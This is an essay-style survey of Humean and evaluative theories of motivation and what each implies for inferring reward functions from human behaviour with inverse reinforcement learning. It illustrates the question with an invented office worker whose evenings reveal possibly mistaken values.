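# Humean and evaluative theories of motivation as foundations for inferring rewards from human behaviour

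## Two accounts of why people act, and how rewards are inferred from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what people want from what they do. An IRL program takes a record of behaviour, such as the routes drivers chose, and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. The program's designers assume that the person was pursuing this reward. The program cannot infer the reward from behaviour without a further assumption about how wanting leads to acting, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

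On the Humean account, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, people act on desires, which are neither true nor false. On the evaluative account, people act on what they think is good or worth doing, and they can be wrong about it. A record of someone's choices is therefore evidence of what she wanted on the Humean account, and of what she thought was worth having, rightly or wrongly, on the evaluative account.

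### Belief, desire and direction of fit

A belief is a state in which a person takes something to be so, for instance that the shop closes at six. A desire, in the broad sense philosophers use, is a state that moves a person to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. If she can't have one at once, she will feel the urge to, keep thinking about tea, and find the idea of it pleasant, and tea will seem to her a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. The most widely held theory defines desire by its effect on action, so that to desire tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get it. A rival family of theories defines desire by evaluation, so that to desire tea is to believe that tea is good, or for tea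 to appear good.

Beliefs and desires also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in her book *Intention*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be foolish to correct it by crossing out "butter". But if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes. A belief is like the notes because it is mistaken when it doesn't match the world, so its direction of fit is mind-to-world. A desire is like the list, since a mismatch means that the world does not yet fit it, and its direction of fit is world-to-mind. So a reasonable person who sees that it is raining stops believing that the day is dry, but can still want a dry day. *Direction of Fit* (2013)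 reports that some philosophers have tried to ground Hume's view of motivation on this contrast, and Michael Smith's attempt is the best known.

The Humean account holds that action requires a desire and a belief about means, and that beliefs alone, including beliefs about value, cannot produce a basic desire, one held for its own sake. Sinhababu (2009) states this as two theses in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. The first is that every action requires a desire, and that no mental state besides a desire and a belief about means is necessary. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is already among its premises. Someone who wants to be fit and learns that swimming would make her fit may reason her way to wanting to swim. She could not reason her way to a desire for fitness from beliefs alone, even the belief that fitness is valuable. Smith's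 version of the Humean account in *The Moral Problem* has no counterpart to the second thesis, and Sinhababu objects that without it "reason seems to be passion's master rather than its slave", the reverse of Hume's dictum. Neither thesis implies that people are selfish or seek only pleasure, since a desire can be for anything. Sinhababu also counts aversions, such as the wish not to miss a flight, as desires.

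On the evaluative account, people act on judgments or appearances of what is good or worth doing, and these can be mistaken. The best-known form of this account is the "guise of the good" thesis. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, states it as the view that agents in some way think that whatever they desire or pursue is good. "Good" here need not mean morally good, since a thief can see the contents of a safe as good. Action aims at the good as belief aims at truth, and both can miss. Tenenbaum remarks that most defenders of the thesis accept that people often pursue things that are not good. Such mistakes are possible only if what is good is at least partly independent of what people want. Thomas Hobbes held that people call good whatever they desire, and on that definition nobody could desire the wrong thing.

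Humean and evaluative theorists both accept that people have desires, act on beliefs about means, and judge what is worthwhile. They disagree about whether the state that moves a person to act contains something that can be correct or incorrect, as the detective's notes can.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the problem of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In reinforcement learning, designers supply the reward function in advance, and the program tries to find a good policy, a rule that gives the probability of taking each available action in each situation. The reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows what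 the reward function should be for many tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. People can do these tasks, however, and others can watch them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the reverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

Imitation learning, a neighbouring field, instead copies the behaviour without inferring a reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that a copied policy can fail in an environment with different dynamics or new constraints, whereas the expert's reward function, if one could recover it, would show what to do there. Economists have inferred preferences for a similar purpose for much longer, in work that Rawat and Rust trace back to the 1940s. Denmark, for example, has long taxed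 new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data could not show the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what they would do under other rates. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

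Economists usually speak of a utility function rather than a reward function. A utility function gives higher numbers to the outcomes a person prefers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite theorems showing that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, some utility function represents them, and the person can be described as maximising its expected value. The terms "utility" and "reward" overlap heavily, and Rawat and Rust use them for the same object. Writers who separate them usually assign reward to single states or actions and add it up over time, while they assign utility to whole outcomes. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, traces economists' habit of inferring preferences from actions to the same tradition as the Humean account, in which desires are scientifically legitimate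 because they show in what people do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think utility functions leave out the reasons for which people act.

To infer a reward function from behaviour, a researcher must first assume a choice model, a rule that turns a reward function and beliefs into behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli call it the model of behaviour, and describe it as the relationship that an IRL algorithm has to invert. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, uses the choice model to predict how someone with that reward would behave, and adjusts the candidate until the predicted behaviour fits the observed behaviour as closely as possible. Often more than one reward function fits. The answer also depends on the choice model, because two researchers can infer different rewards from the same behaviour if one assumes that people always choose perfectly and the other assumes that they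 often make mistakes.

The simplest choice model has the person always take the action with the highest value. It runs into trouble almost at once, since people in what looks like the same situation do different things on different days, and a strict maximiser (ties aside) would not. Researchers therefore mostly use models with some randomness in them. The most common in machine learning is the Boltzmann-rational model, which borrows its form from statistical mechanics:

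P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

In words, the probability that the person takes action *a* is proportional to the exponential of β times the reward of *a*. If the action's results are uncertain or delayed, its expected value replaces R(*a*). Better options are more likely, but worse ones are still possible. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the higher-valued option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β increases, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Some derivations of the formula attribute the randomness to the person's mistakes, and others to influences on her that the observer cannot see. Developers also use this kind of model well beyond IRL. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, they use it to turn people's comparisons of pairs of outputs into a reward function.

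### Mara's evenings

Mara, an invented office worker, spends 80 of 100 free evenings working late for a promotion and the other 20 with her friends. Two years later the proportions are reversed, though neither the job nor her friends have changed. Asked why, she says she had been wrong about what prestige is worth. She had known all the ordinary facts from the start: what the post paid, how good her chances were, what the work was like, and what she was missing when she stayed at her desk.

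On one reading, Mara's desire changed from wanting prestige more than company to wanting company more. Her early evenings were not a mistake, because a basic desire has nothing to be mistaken about, and they accurately reflect what she wanted at the time. A Humean who takes this view can still explain why Mara calls her old self wrong by saying that she is judging it by the desires she has now.

The other reading is her own account, that in the first period she falsely judged prestige to be worth more than time with her friends, and has since corrected that judgment. How she spent her evenings in that period then shows what she thought worthwhile, but is poor evidence of what was worthwhile. If such judgments can be true or false, though, she may have been right the first time and be mistaken now.

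Suppose a software assistant had learned a reward function from the first 100 evenings and begun to run Mara's calendar, declining invitations and keeping the hours after six clear for work. If her desire later changed, the assistant served her well until then, and its fault was failing to detect the change. Fresh data would fix this. If she had instead been mistaken about what was worthwhile, the assistant was helping her act on that mistake from its first day, and more efficiently than she could have alone. Newer evenings would not be enough to correct this, because they too would record only what she currently takes to be worthwhile. The assistant's designers would have had to treat the inferred reward as fallible evidence about what is good for Mara, even while it predicted her choices perfectly well.

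The Boltzmann-rational model can account for the 20 evenings with friends in the first period, because it always gives the lower-valued option some chance of being chosen. But β describes only unsystematic departures from the best choice, and people also make systematic errors that push their choices in one direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the model for this limitation. Variations on Mara's case show how differently these systematic errors can arise.

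Suppose first that the firm has already promised the post to someone else, and Mara does not know it. She stays late because she believes the extra hours will win her the promotion. This is a factual error, a false belief about what the world is like or what an action will cause. If she learned the truth, she would go out with her friends, even though she cared just as much about prestige and about them as before. Humeans and their opponents can agree on this description, because her false belief is about means, and both accounts allow for such beliefs.

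In a second variation, the post is open and Mara wins it. The title, the larger office and her colleagues' deference are all as she had pictured them, but she concludes that they were never worth the evenings she gave up. If she is right, she had made an evaluative error, which is a mistaken judgment about how good or worthwhile something is, made with the ordinary facts known. No further information about the job could have corrected it, and if asked on one of those evenings whether she was spending it well, she would have said yes. A Humean might say instead that her desire faded once she had satisfied it, or that she had misjudged how the deference would feel, which would make her error factual. The line between the two errors is therefore open to dispute, and the stipulation that Mara knew the ordinary facts is meant to keep them apart.

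Finally, suppose that Mara thinks all along that an evening with her friends would be better. She is free to leave at six, and nobody would hold it against her, but she stays at her desk. This is weakness of will, acting against one's own judgment of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's definition, on which the agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Someone who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal while granting that the cereal is healthier is therefore not weak-willed if he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. Weakness need not involve a loss of control either. J. L. Austin described a diner who helps himself to two portions of a shared ice-cream dessert, calmly and even with finesse. Socrates denied that anyone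 acts against their own judgment of what is best. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) discusses Richard Holton's proposal to use the term differently, so that the central cases are failures to act on one's intentions, whatever one judges best. The older sense is more useful for inferring rewards, because it picks out cases where what a person does differs from what she thinks worth doing at that very moment. If asked at eight o'clock whether she was spending the evening well, this Mara would answer no, and an assistant that took her late hours to show how worthwhile she thinks prestige is would be wrong even about her present opinion.

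## The Humean account: desires that evidence about value cannot correct

Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), contains his best-known sentence on motivation: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He used "passions" to mean desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and grief, and "reason" to mean the capacity to work out what is true, whether by calculating or by learning what causes what. In his view, reasoning can direct an impulse to act but cannot supply one. A merchant, for example, adds up what a customer owes only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Learning that one thing causes another does not change what he does if he cares about neither.

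Hume inferred that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only an opposing impulse could do that. He thought that when people speak of reason struggling with passion, they are describing two passions, a violent one and a calm one that they mistake for reason because they hardly feel it. His examples of calm passions include the love of life, kindness to children and a "general appetite to good". He could therefore accept that people pursue what is good, while denying that judging something to be good could move them without such an appetite.

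Hume also argued that a passion cannot be mistaken, because it is an "original existence" and not a copy of something else that it could misrepresent. We can call a passion unreasonable only loosely, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that will not achieve her end. Even then, the judgment is mistaken, not the passion. Hume accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good" to a greater one. By this standard, the Mara who stays at her desk while thinking that an evening with her friends would be better is not going against reason.

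Facts can still correct many desires. Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and says that "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and drinks from a glass without knowing that it holds gin mixed with petrol. His desire to drink from this glass is derived from his desire for a gin and tonic and his belief that the glass contains one, so learning the truth would remove it. An observer who did not know what the man believed might infer that he likes petrol. A false belief can also keep a derived desire from forming, as when someone who wants to buy a Picasso does not realise that the painting in front of him is one.

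Smith thinks that Hume's account of derived desires omits at least one norm of practical reason, that people should want what they believe to be the means to their ends. Suppose the collector knows that the painting is a Picasso and still has no desire to buy it. He seems irrational, yet there may be nothing wrong with his beliefs, so Smith concludes that the fault must be in how he forms desires. The norm needs qualifying, because Smith wants money and could get it by killing his wife for the insurance, but given what else he wants, he is not irrational for having no desire to do so. Rationalists such as Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard go further and argue that a desire for the end cannot by itself explain why people are motivated to take the means. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, replies for the Humeans that to desire an end is already to engage in mental activity aimed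 at bringing it about, so that a person with no motivation towards any means would not desire the end.

### Smith's argument from goals

Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept as it stands. He compared being angry with being more than five feet tall, but a desire for tea is about tea, and a person's height is not about anything. Michael Smith found a way to keep Hume's conclusion without this claim. He published his argument as *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and restated it the following year in *Reason and Desire*. It has three premises:

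1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. Desires are states that the world is supposed to fit, and beliefs are not.

Therefore every motivating reason includes a desire.

A motivating reason explains psychologically why someone acted, whether or not it justified the action. Smith's first premise is that such explanations give the person's purpose, as when we say that Mara stayed late in order to be promoted. The second premise applies direction of fit to purposes. When Mara finds that she is not yet promoted, she has grounds for changing the world, by working harder, but none for giving up the goal. The third premise is the contrast between the shopper's list and the detective's notes. Danielle Bromwich quotes a passage in which Smith restates this contrast without the metaphor of fit,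 as a difference in how a perception that something is not so affects a belief that it is so and a desire that it be so.

Critics have most reason to question the third premise. A man may be convinced that it would be good to visit his sister. He would lose this conviction if someone showed him that a visit would do no good, so in this respect it is a belief. But it survives the discovery that he has not yet visited her, and it may dispose him to buy a ticket, as a desire would. These facts are compatible because the evidence that would correct him is about whether visiting is good, while his disposition is to make the visit. Smith replies in *The Moral Problem* that someone can have the conviction without the disposition. A depressed man may remain certain that he ought to go and feel no inclination to. This is good evidence that the two are distinct, though an opponent can say that depression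 blocks an effect the conviction would normally have by itself. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit thought that Smith had missed the central issue and that Smith's arguments would not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

### What a Humean has to accept

Even if Smith's argument succeeds, it supports only Sinhababu's first thesis, which is about action. It does not support the second, that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among its premises. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) strengthens both theses. A person is motivated to act if and only if she desires an end and believes that the act would make that end more probable. Reasoning gives her a desire for a means if and only if it combines her desire for an end with a belief that the means would make the end more probable, and it removes the desire if and only if it breaks up such a combination.

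A desire and a belief about means therefore suffice for motivation, but not always for action, since a person may be more strongly motivated to do something else. According to Sinhababu's earlier paper, a person's motivation is stronger the stronger her desire is and the more likely she thinks success is, and she starts on whatever she is most motivated to do. This is close to maximising expected value, which helps explain why a Humean psychology and a utility function seem to fit together so well.

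The second thesis restricts only reasoning, so desires can still change in many other ways. Hume thought that people want a thing more when they picture it vividly. In one of his examples, the Athenian leader Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the other Greeks' ships. The Athenians knew only that the plan was advantageous and unjust, and they voted unanimously against it. Hume suspected that they might have voted otherwise if they could have pictured what naval supremacy would bring them. Mara's desire for prestige could likewise have faded without any reasoning, because she no longer pictured her colleagues' deference so vividly.

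Discussions of the Humean account often run together three claims:

- To desire something is to be disposed to act so as to get it.
- Nobody can rationally assess a basic desire.
- A person's preferences are whatever her choices reveal.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare move from Smith's dispositional account of desire to the economists' idea of revealed preference, and describe something "attractively hard-headed" in it. But someone who accepts the dispositional account has good reason to reject revealed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango, has none in the house and can't be bothered to go to the shop. She is disposed to get one, and would if it were less trouble, but she makes no choice that reveals this. The man with the petrol does make a choice, but it reveals what he wants only to someone who knows what he thinks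 is in the glass. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, complains that the Humean conception has no settled account of what a desire is. On the view she calls orthodox, desires are events in the world with causal power, so people can disagree about which desire someone has.

Individual Humeans accept different parts of this view. Hume held that basic desires are beyond rational criticism, but in *Of liberty and necessity* he counted desire among the impressions that arise immediately "from good or evil, from pain or pleasure", and an impression is something a person feels, not a disposition. Smith defines desires by dispositions and thinks that reason can assess them. Sinhababu thinks that a disposition to act is only one aspect of desire. None of the three has to accept the claim about revealed preference. A researcher can therefore be a Humean and still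 treat an inferred reward function as a hypothesis about a person's state of mind. The person's choices are evidence about that state, but they can be misleading.

### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a test for the idea that a desire is just a disposition to act. In his essay *Putting Rationality in its Place*, he imagined a man who tries to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man does not want to hear music, news or anything else. He sees nothing good in a radio's being on, and he is not turning it on as a means to something else. Quinn thought that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on radios, and that a desire must involve more than a disposition to act if it is to make sense of what a person does.

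A Humean might first ask whether Quinn's man has a desire or only a tic. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but has no desire to, so dispositional theorists have refined their definition to require that a person with a desire be disposed to do whatever she believes will bring about what she desires. Quinn's man fails this test if he would only ever press a switch in front of him, but passes if he would also look for batteries. Dennis Stampe pointed out that the test still counts some dispositions that are not desires. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault may find herself serving that way, though she does not want to double-fault.

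Smith can also accept that the man has a desire but deny that much follows from it. The desire explains why he crosses the room to the radio, and so gives him a motivating reason. Smith's argument does not address whether he has any justification for going there. This reply protects the Humean account of motivation, but it gives up the idea that a person always has some justification for doing what she is disposed to do. Quinn's case is much harder for a Humean who wants to keep both.

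Other philosophers have held that there is more to desire than a disposition to act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Galen Strawson held that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. He argued that creatures who could feel but not act would still have desires. Timothy Schroeder identified desire with a kind of unconscious learning, driven by the brain's dopamine system, in which some outcomes act as rewards and strengthen whatever led to them. "Reward" here means a signal in the brain, not the function that an observer infers. He argued that pleasure is an effect of this system, partly on the grounds that rats without a working dopamine system can still enjoy tastes.

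Sinhababu keeps the disposition to act and adds effects on feeling and attention. Someone who wants a thing feels pleasure when it becomes more likely or when she pictures it vividly, and her attention goes to whatever she associates with it. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen and sees a coconut cream pie on the table notices the pie, not the wood grain. If Quinn's man feels no pleasure when a radio comes on, feels no disappointment when it won't, and never thinks of radios until he sees one, he lacks much of what normally goes with a desire. This lack may explain, without reference to value, why he seems so strange.

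Suppose, however, that the man enjoys getting radios to come on, and daydreams about it. He now has a desire on all these accounts, and he seems much less baffling, like someone with an odd hobby. Humeans can say that the pleasure and the daydreams made the difference. A defender of the evaluative account can say that the man now sees something good in what he does, namely the enjoyment. T. M. Scanlon's account of desire goes partway towards this second answer. It holds that when a person desires something, the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light and draws her attention to apparent reasons for it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether enjoying something already involves taking it to be good. The man's behaviour with radios will not settle this, because a reward function that scored radios being on highly would predict it equally well on either view.

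### Desires that reasons produce

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel objects to the Humean account while granting that a desire lies behind every intentional action. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over people. Others, which he called motivated desires, are arrived at "by decision and after deliberation". If a hungry woman finds nothing to eat in the fridge and wants to go shopping, her desire to shop is motivated by another desire, hunger. But she might also go shopping after a large meal because she will be hungry tomorrow. She then wants to provide for tomorrow, but Nagel thought that others may ascribe this desire to her simply because the prospect of tomorrow's hunger moves her. If her having the desire merely follows from her being moved by this reason, the desire cannot explain why the reason moved her.

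If Nagel is right, Smith's conclusion could be true but give Humeans little support, because every action would involve a desire but the motivation would not always start with it. Smith replies that Nagel has misdescribed the issue. To motivate a desire, a state would have to embody a goal, and by the argument from direction of fit no belief can do that. But Smith allows that a belief might explain a desire in another way. A woman who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, concludes that the match is off. Those two beliefs explain her conclusion, but they are not her motives for drawing it. Smith's argument does not rule out that beliefs can rationally lead to desires in the same way. This concedes a good deal to Nagel, whose main point was that a new desire need not arise from an existing one.

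Nagel also described someone who realises that his heel is causing the pain in another man's gouty toe, and who then wants to move his foot. Donald Davidson suggested that people who give such explanations take a background desire for granted, such as the desire not to hurt others. Smith finds everyday talk too unsystematic to show whether there is always such a desire. May (2013) disagrees, arguing in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* that the Humean theory rules out some of the ways people ordinarily explain actions, and that the burden of proof therefore falls on the Humeans.

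Sinhababu takes up the challenge using an example from Stephen Darwall. A woman named Roberta learns that other people are suffering, is shocked and dismayed, and forms a desire to help them, apparently from her new beliefs alone. Sinhababu answers that her dismay is evidence of a desire she already had. Vivid evidence of something distresses people who are averse to it, so he infers that Roberta was averse to suffering before she heard the news. This inference isn't secure, because if the news could create an aversion on the spot, the new aversion would produce the same dismay. Sinhababu therefore has to compare whole theories, and he does present the Humean theory as an empirical claim about human beings, to be judged by how simply it explains what they do, think and feel.

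### Beliefs that single out goals

Michael Huemer, in *Moral Motivation*, argues that the Humean account seems plausible only because its defenders choose the wrong beliefs as examples. For example, someone at Union Station may believe that the airport train is about to leave. That belief doesn't settle whether she should board, since she might want to get to the airport or to avoid it, but the belief that going to the airport is good does. Huemer says that evaluative beliefs single out goals by definition, so they don't need a desire to supply one.

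A Humean can accept that this belief singles out a goal but deny that having the belief amounts to having the goal. A traveller may believe that going to the airport would be good and still stay on the bench, just as Mara may judge that an evening with her friends would be better and still stay at her desk. Huemer claims only that such beliefs sometimes move people, and he presents Humeans with a dilemma. If "desire" covers prudence and moral judgment as well as appetites and emotions, the claim that all action comes from desire is trivial. If it covers only appetites and emotions, the claim is false, since people sometimes refrain from doing what they want because they judge it unwise or unjust.

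Sinhababu answers this kind of dilemma by arguing that desires, in his sense, have effects that beliefs lack, and that these effects appear even when people say they are acting from duty. A teacher has promised to return papers by the morning, and friends stop by on their way to a party. The thought of the party excites him, and the thought of facing his students empty-handed makes him anxious. If the promise moved him through a positive desire, he should feel disappointed at the prospect of breaking it. Instead he feels anxious, and would be relieved if he were let off, which is how people feel about things they are averse to, such as being stung by bees. Sinhababu concludes that the teacher is averse to breaking his promise. He argues that both sides need aversions to explain how people feel about bee stings, so a theory that also uses them to explain the teacher's motivation is simpler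 than one that adds beliefs that can motivate on their own. The argument gives the word "desire" some content, but it is weaker against an opponent who holds that the teacher's belief about his duty produced the aversion, since that view predicts the same anxiety.

Humeans can also give beliefs about value a large role in motivation, provided that those beliefs serve some desire. Sinhababu allows that someone who wants not to do wrong, and who believes that lying is wrong, can be motivated not to lie. Hume's general appetite to good could work in the same way. Suppose Mara wanted all along to spend her evenings on whatever is most worthwhile. Her desire for prestige was then derived, like the desire for the glass, and depended on her belief that prestige is worth more than company. If that belief was false, a Humean can accept her own account of what went wrong. But if she wanted prestige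 for its own sake, a Humean who holds Sinhababu's second thesis must say that she could not have reasoned her way out of wanting it from evidence about its worth, unless that evidence bore on some other desire she had. Her 80 late evenings would look the same whether or not her desire for prestige was derived.

### Humean about motives, not about reasons

Smith combines a Humean account of what moves people with a non-Humean account of what they have reason to do. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the difference with a drunk man standing on someone's foot. His motivating reason for staying there is his desire to hurt the other person, together with his belief that standing there hurts them. But he has a normative reason, one that ought to guide him, to get off.

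In *The Moral Problem*, Smith held that a person has a normative reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. On this definition, finding out what she has reason to do takes some thought, and she can get it wrong. Smith also held that beliefs about such reasons can change what people want. A woman who comes to believe that she would want to see more of her friends if she were fully rational will, to the extent that she is rational, start to want it. In a retrospective on the book, Smith says he is still convinced of this kind of moral rationalism.

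Critics object to the combination from both sides. Sinhababu accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians" by letting beliefs about reasons create desires. Huemer doubts that imagining a person as better informed and more coherent can improve on her actual desires unless we already rely on facts about what is good. Vividly imagining the plight of starving people may move someone to give money, and imagining her own operation just as vividly may make her refuse surgery that she needs. Huemer thinks she should act on the first desire and not the second, because helping the starving is good and avoiding the operation is bad. He adds that coherence matters for beliefs because they aim at truth, which desires do not. Smith would have to reply that reason sets standards for desires directly, as he thinks it does when it requires people to want the means to their ends.

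If Smith is right, Mara's desires at the time fully explain her late evenings, but she may still have had more reason to spend them with her friends. Coming to believe this could have given her a new desire without depending on any desire she already had. Under Sinhababu's second thesis, the belief could have given her a new desire only by combining with an existing one, such as a desire to do what she had most reason to do.

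## The evaluative account: acting on what one takes to be good

*The Guise of the Good*, a survey article, introduces the evaluative account with the example of a writer who stops work to put drops in his tired eyes. On the Humean account, his desire to relieve his eyes and his belief that the drops would do so are enough to explain his action. The evaluative account also requires that using the drops seemed to him a good idea. It would have seemed so even if he had made a factual error, such as picking up an irritating saline solution by mistake, or something closer to an evaluative error, such as knowingly using a powerful antibiotic and preferring to ignore its side effects.

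The "guise of the good" thesis generalises from such cases. On this view, a person need only see some good in whatever she desires or intentionally does, where "good" stands in for more specific notions, such as the beneficial, the agreeable, the beautiful or the lesser evil. When the writer wants to rest his eyes, seeing this as worth doing is part of wanting it. The thesis does not involve a general desire for goodness that this and every other desire serves, though Hume's general appetite to good might be such a desire. Defenders also mean the thesis as an account of what desire or intentional action is, not just of how most people usually behave.

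The idea goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and its name comes from Thomas Aquinas, who held that people will whatever they will under the aspect of the good. Orsi's *The modern guise of the good* traces its later history. Francisco Suárez, like Aquinas, thought that a thing's goodness moves a rational being to pursue it. Hobbes, who defined the good by what people desire, held instead that desire alone moves them. John Locke first thought that people always pursue the greatest apparent good, but later accepted that they can prefer less than the greatest good they acknowledge, and explained their actions by a felt "uneasiness". After Kant, the thesis fell into relative obscurity until Anscombe's *Intention* appeared in 1957.

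Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, though not for anything. His listener would naturally try to find out what is desirable about it. If he answers that anything can be the object of a desire and he just happens to want this, Anscombe thought he would be talking "fair nonsense". Tenenbaum points out that the example is hard to assess because a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, and one cannot believe a saucer of mud either. Other examples avoid this difficulty, such as wanting to count blades of grass, or Quinn's man with the radios. But an opponent can still insist that these desires are odd yet coherent.

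Donald Davidson had a different reason for connecting desire with value. Suppose a cook wants to improve the taste of his stew and adds sage. If his premises were only "I improve the taste of the stew" and "adding sage will improve the taste", nothing would follow about what to do. Davidson therefore expressed the cook's desire as an evaluation, "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", which together with the belief about sage supports adding it. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, a paper with the same title as the survey, explains that this view is attractive because it makes motivation something like an inference, so that the cook responds to a justification for what he does rather than merely being pushed by a state inside him.

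Joseph Raz gives perhaps the clearest positive argument in *On the Guise of the Good* (2008). He starts from the fact that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. This knowledge isn't enough to make an action intentional, since someone can know that she is slipping on ice. When someone acts intentionally, her beliefs about the action lead her to do it and guide her until she has finished. Raz infers that she approves of the action in light of those beliefs, and so believes it has some value. A Humean can question this inference, because a desire could explain equally well why those particular beliefs led her to act.

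### Beliefs, appearances and reasons

Defenders of the thesis disagree about what kind of mental state it is to take something to be good. Raz thinks it is a belief. He compares intention with fear, which partly consists of the belief that something is dangerous. A person can hold the belief without having it in mind at the time. Raz believed that his mother was 30 when he was born, for example, but when he wrote the paper he had not thought about it for some twenty years. People can also be wrong about whether they hold such a belief. Raz gives the example of a miner who votes to keep his colliery open but insists that the vote will do no good and that he is voting only on principle. Raz replies that the miner does see value in his vote, in a sense of "value" broad enough to include what a sound principle requires. If so, asking people whether they see any good in what they do will not always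 reveal whether they do.

On this version, a person who is mistaken has a false belief, which evidence can correct as it corrects other beliefs. If Mara stayed late because she believed prestige was worth more than company, evidence against that belief gives her grounds to change it. A rational person who stopped believing the late hours were good in any way would also lose the intention to work them, because for Raz the belief is part of the intention. Raz limits the claim to intentions and does not discuss desires in this paper.

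Other philosophers compare taking something to be good with perception. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have in mind a complex appearance, more like seeing that someone looks like Mikhail Gorbachev than like seeing white light, but still distinct from a belief. Stampe argues that a person can consistently say she believes something is good although it does not seem good to her, but cannot consistently say she wants it although it does not seem good to her. On Tenenbaum's related view, desires are appearances of the good and an intention is an unqualified judgment about what to do, so desires relate to intentions as appearances relate to beliefs.

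Something worthless may appear good to a person, and she may then accept the appearance when she should have discounted it. Evidence bears directly only on what she accepts. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, and a desire may likewise persist after a person has concluded that she has no reason to act on it. Scanlon's example is a person who still wants a new computer although she judges that she has no reason to buy one. On this view, evidence could convince Mara that prestige was not worth her evenings and leave her wanting it as much as before. But *The Guise of the Good* also argues that if desires are experiences of apparent value, they are a source of evidence about what is valuable, and it would be difficult to maintain that they systematically lead people into error.

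Other versions of the account replace goodness with reasons. In *The Guise of Reasons*, Alex Gregory proposes that we desire to act only in ways that we believe we have normative reason to act in. He thinks this version fits people like the miner, who aim at no particular good but think they have a reason, and that it explains why desire is connected to action, since reasons for action obviously are and goodness is not. He also identifies desires with these beliefs, a thesis often called "desire as belief". Raz accepts that people act on what they take to be reasons, but thinks that reasons depend on value, so that a belief about reasons is ultimately also about value.

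On this view, a person is mistaken if they treat a consideration as counting in favour of an action when it does not, or think that it counts for more than it does. Mara might have taken her colleagues' deference to be a strong reason to stay when it was a weak one. If her desire is the same thing as this belief, evidence that corrects the belief also changes the desire. Scanlon's version is more complicated because, as the computer case shows, a consideration can still seem to be a reason after the person has judged that it is not one.

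### What could make the judgment wrong

Mara's judgment about prestige can be mistaken only if it fails to meet some standard. One possible standard is a fact about value that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Mara could then be wrong even if she never doubted her judgment and everyone she knew agreed with it. She might also be unable to discover her mistake, since careful thought may not lead her to the facts.

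A different standard is what the person would want after full reflection. Murphy (1999) quotes Peter Railton's proposal that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed" about himself and his circumstances, and free of errors in thinking and in choosing means. Henry Sidgwick also required complete information, while Richard Brandt required only knowledge of established facts. Mara knew all the ordinary facts from the start, so she may already have met Brandt's requirement. She may still have fallen short of Railton's, because she might have known what her friends' company was like without picturing it vividly. If so, the error that looked evaluative was at least partly a failure to take in the facts.

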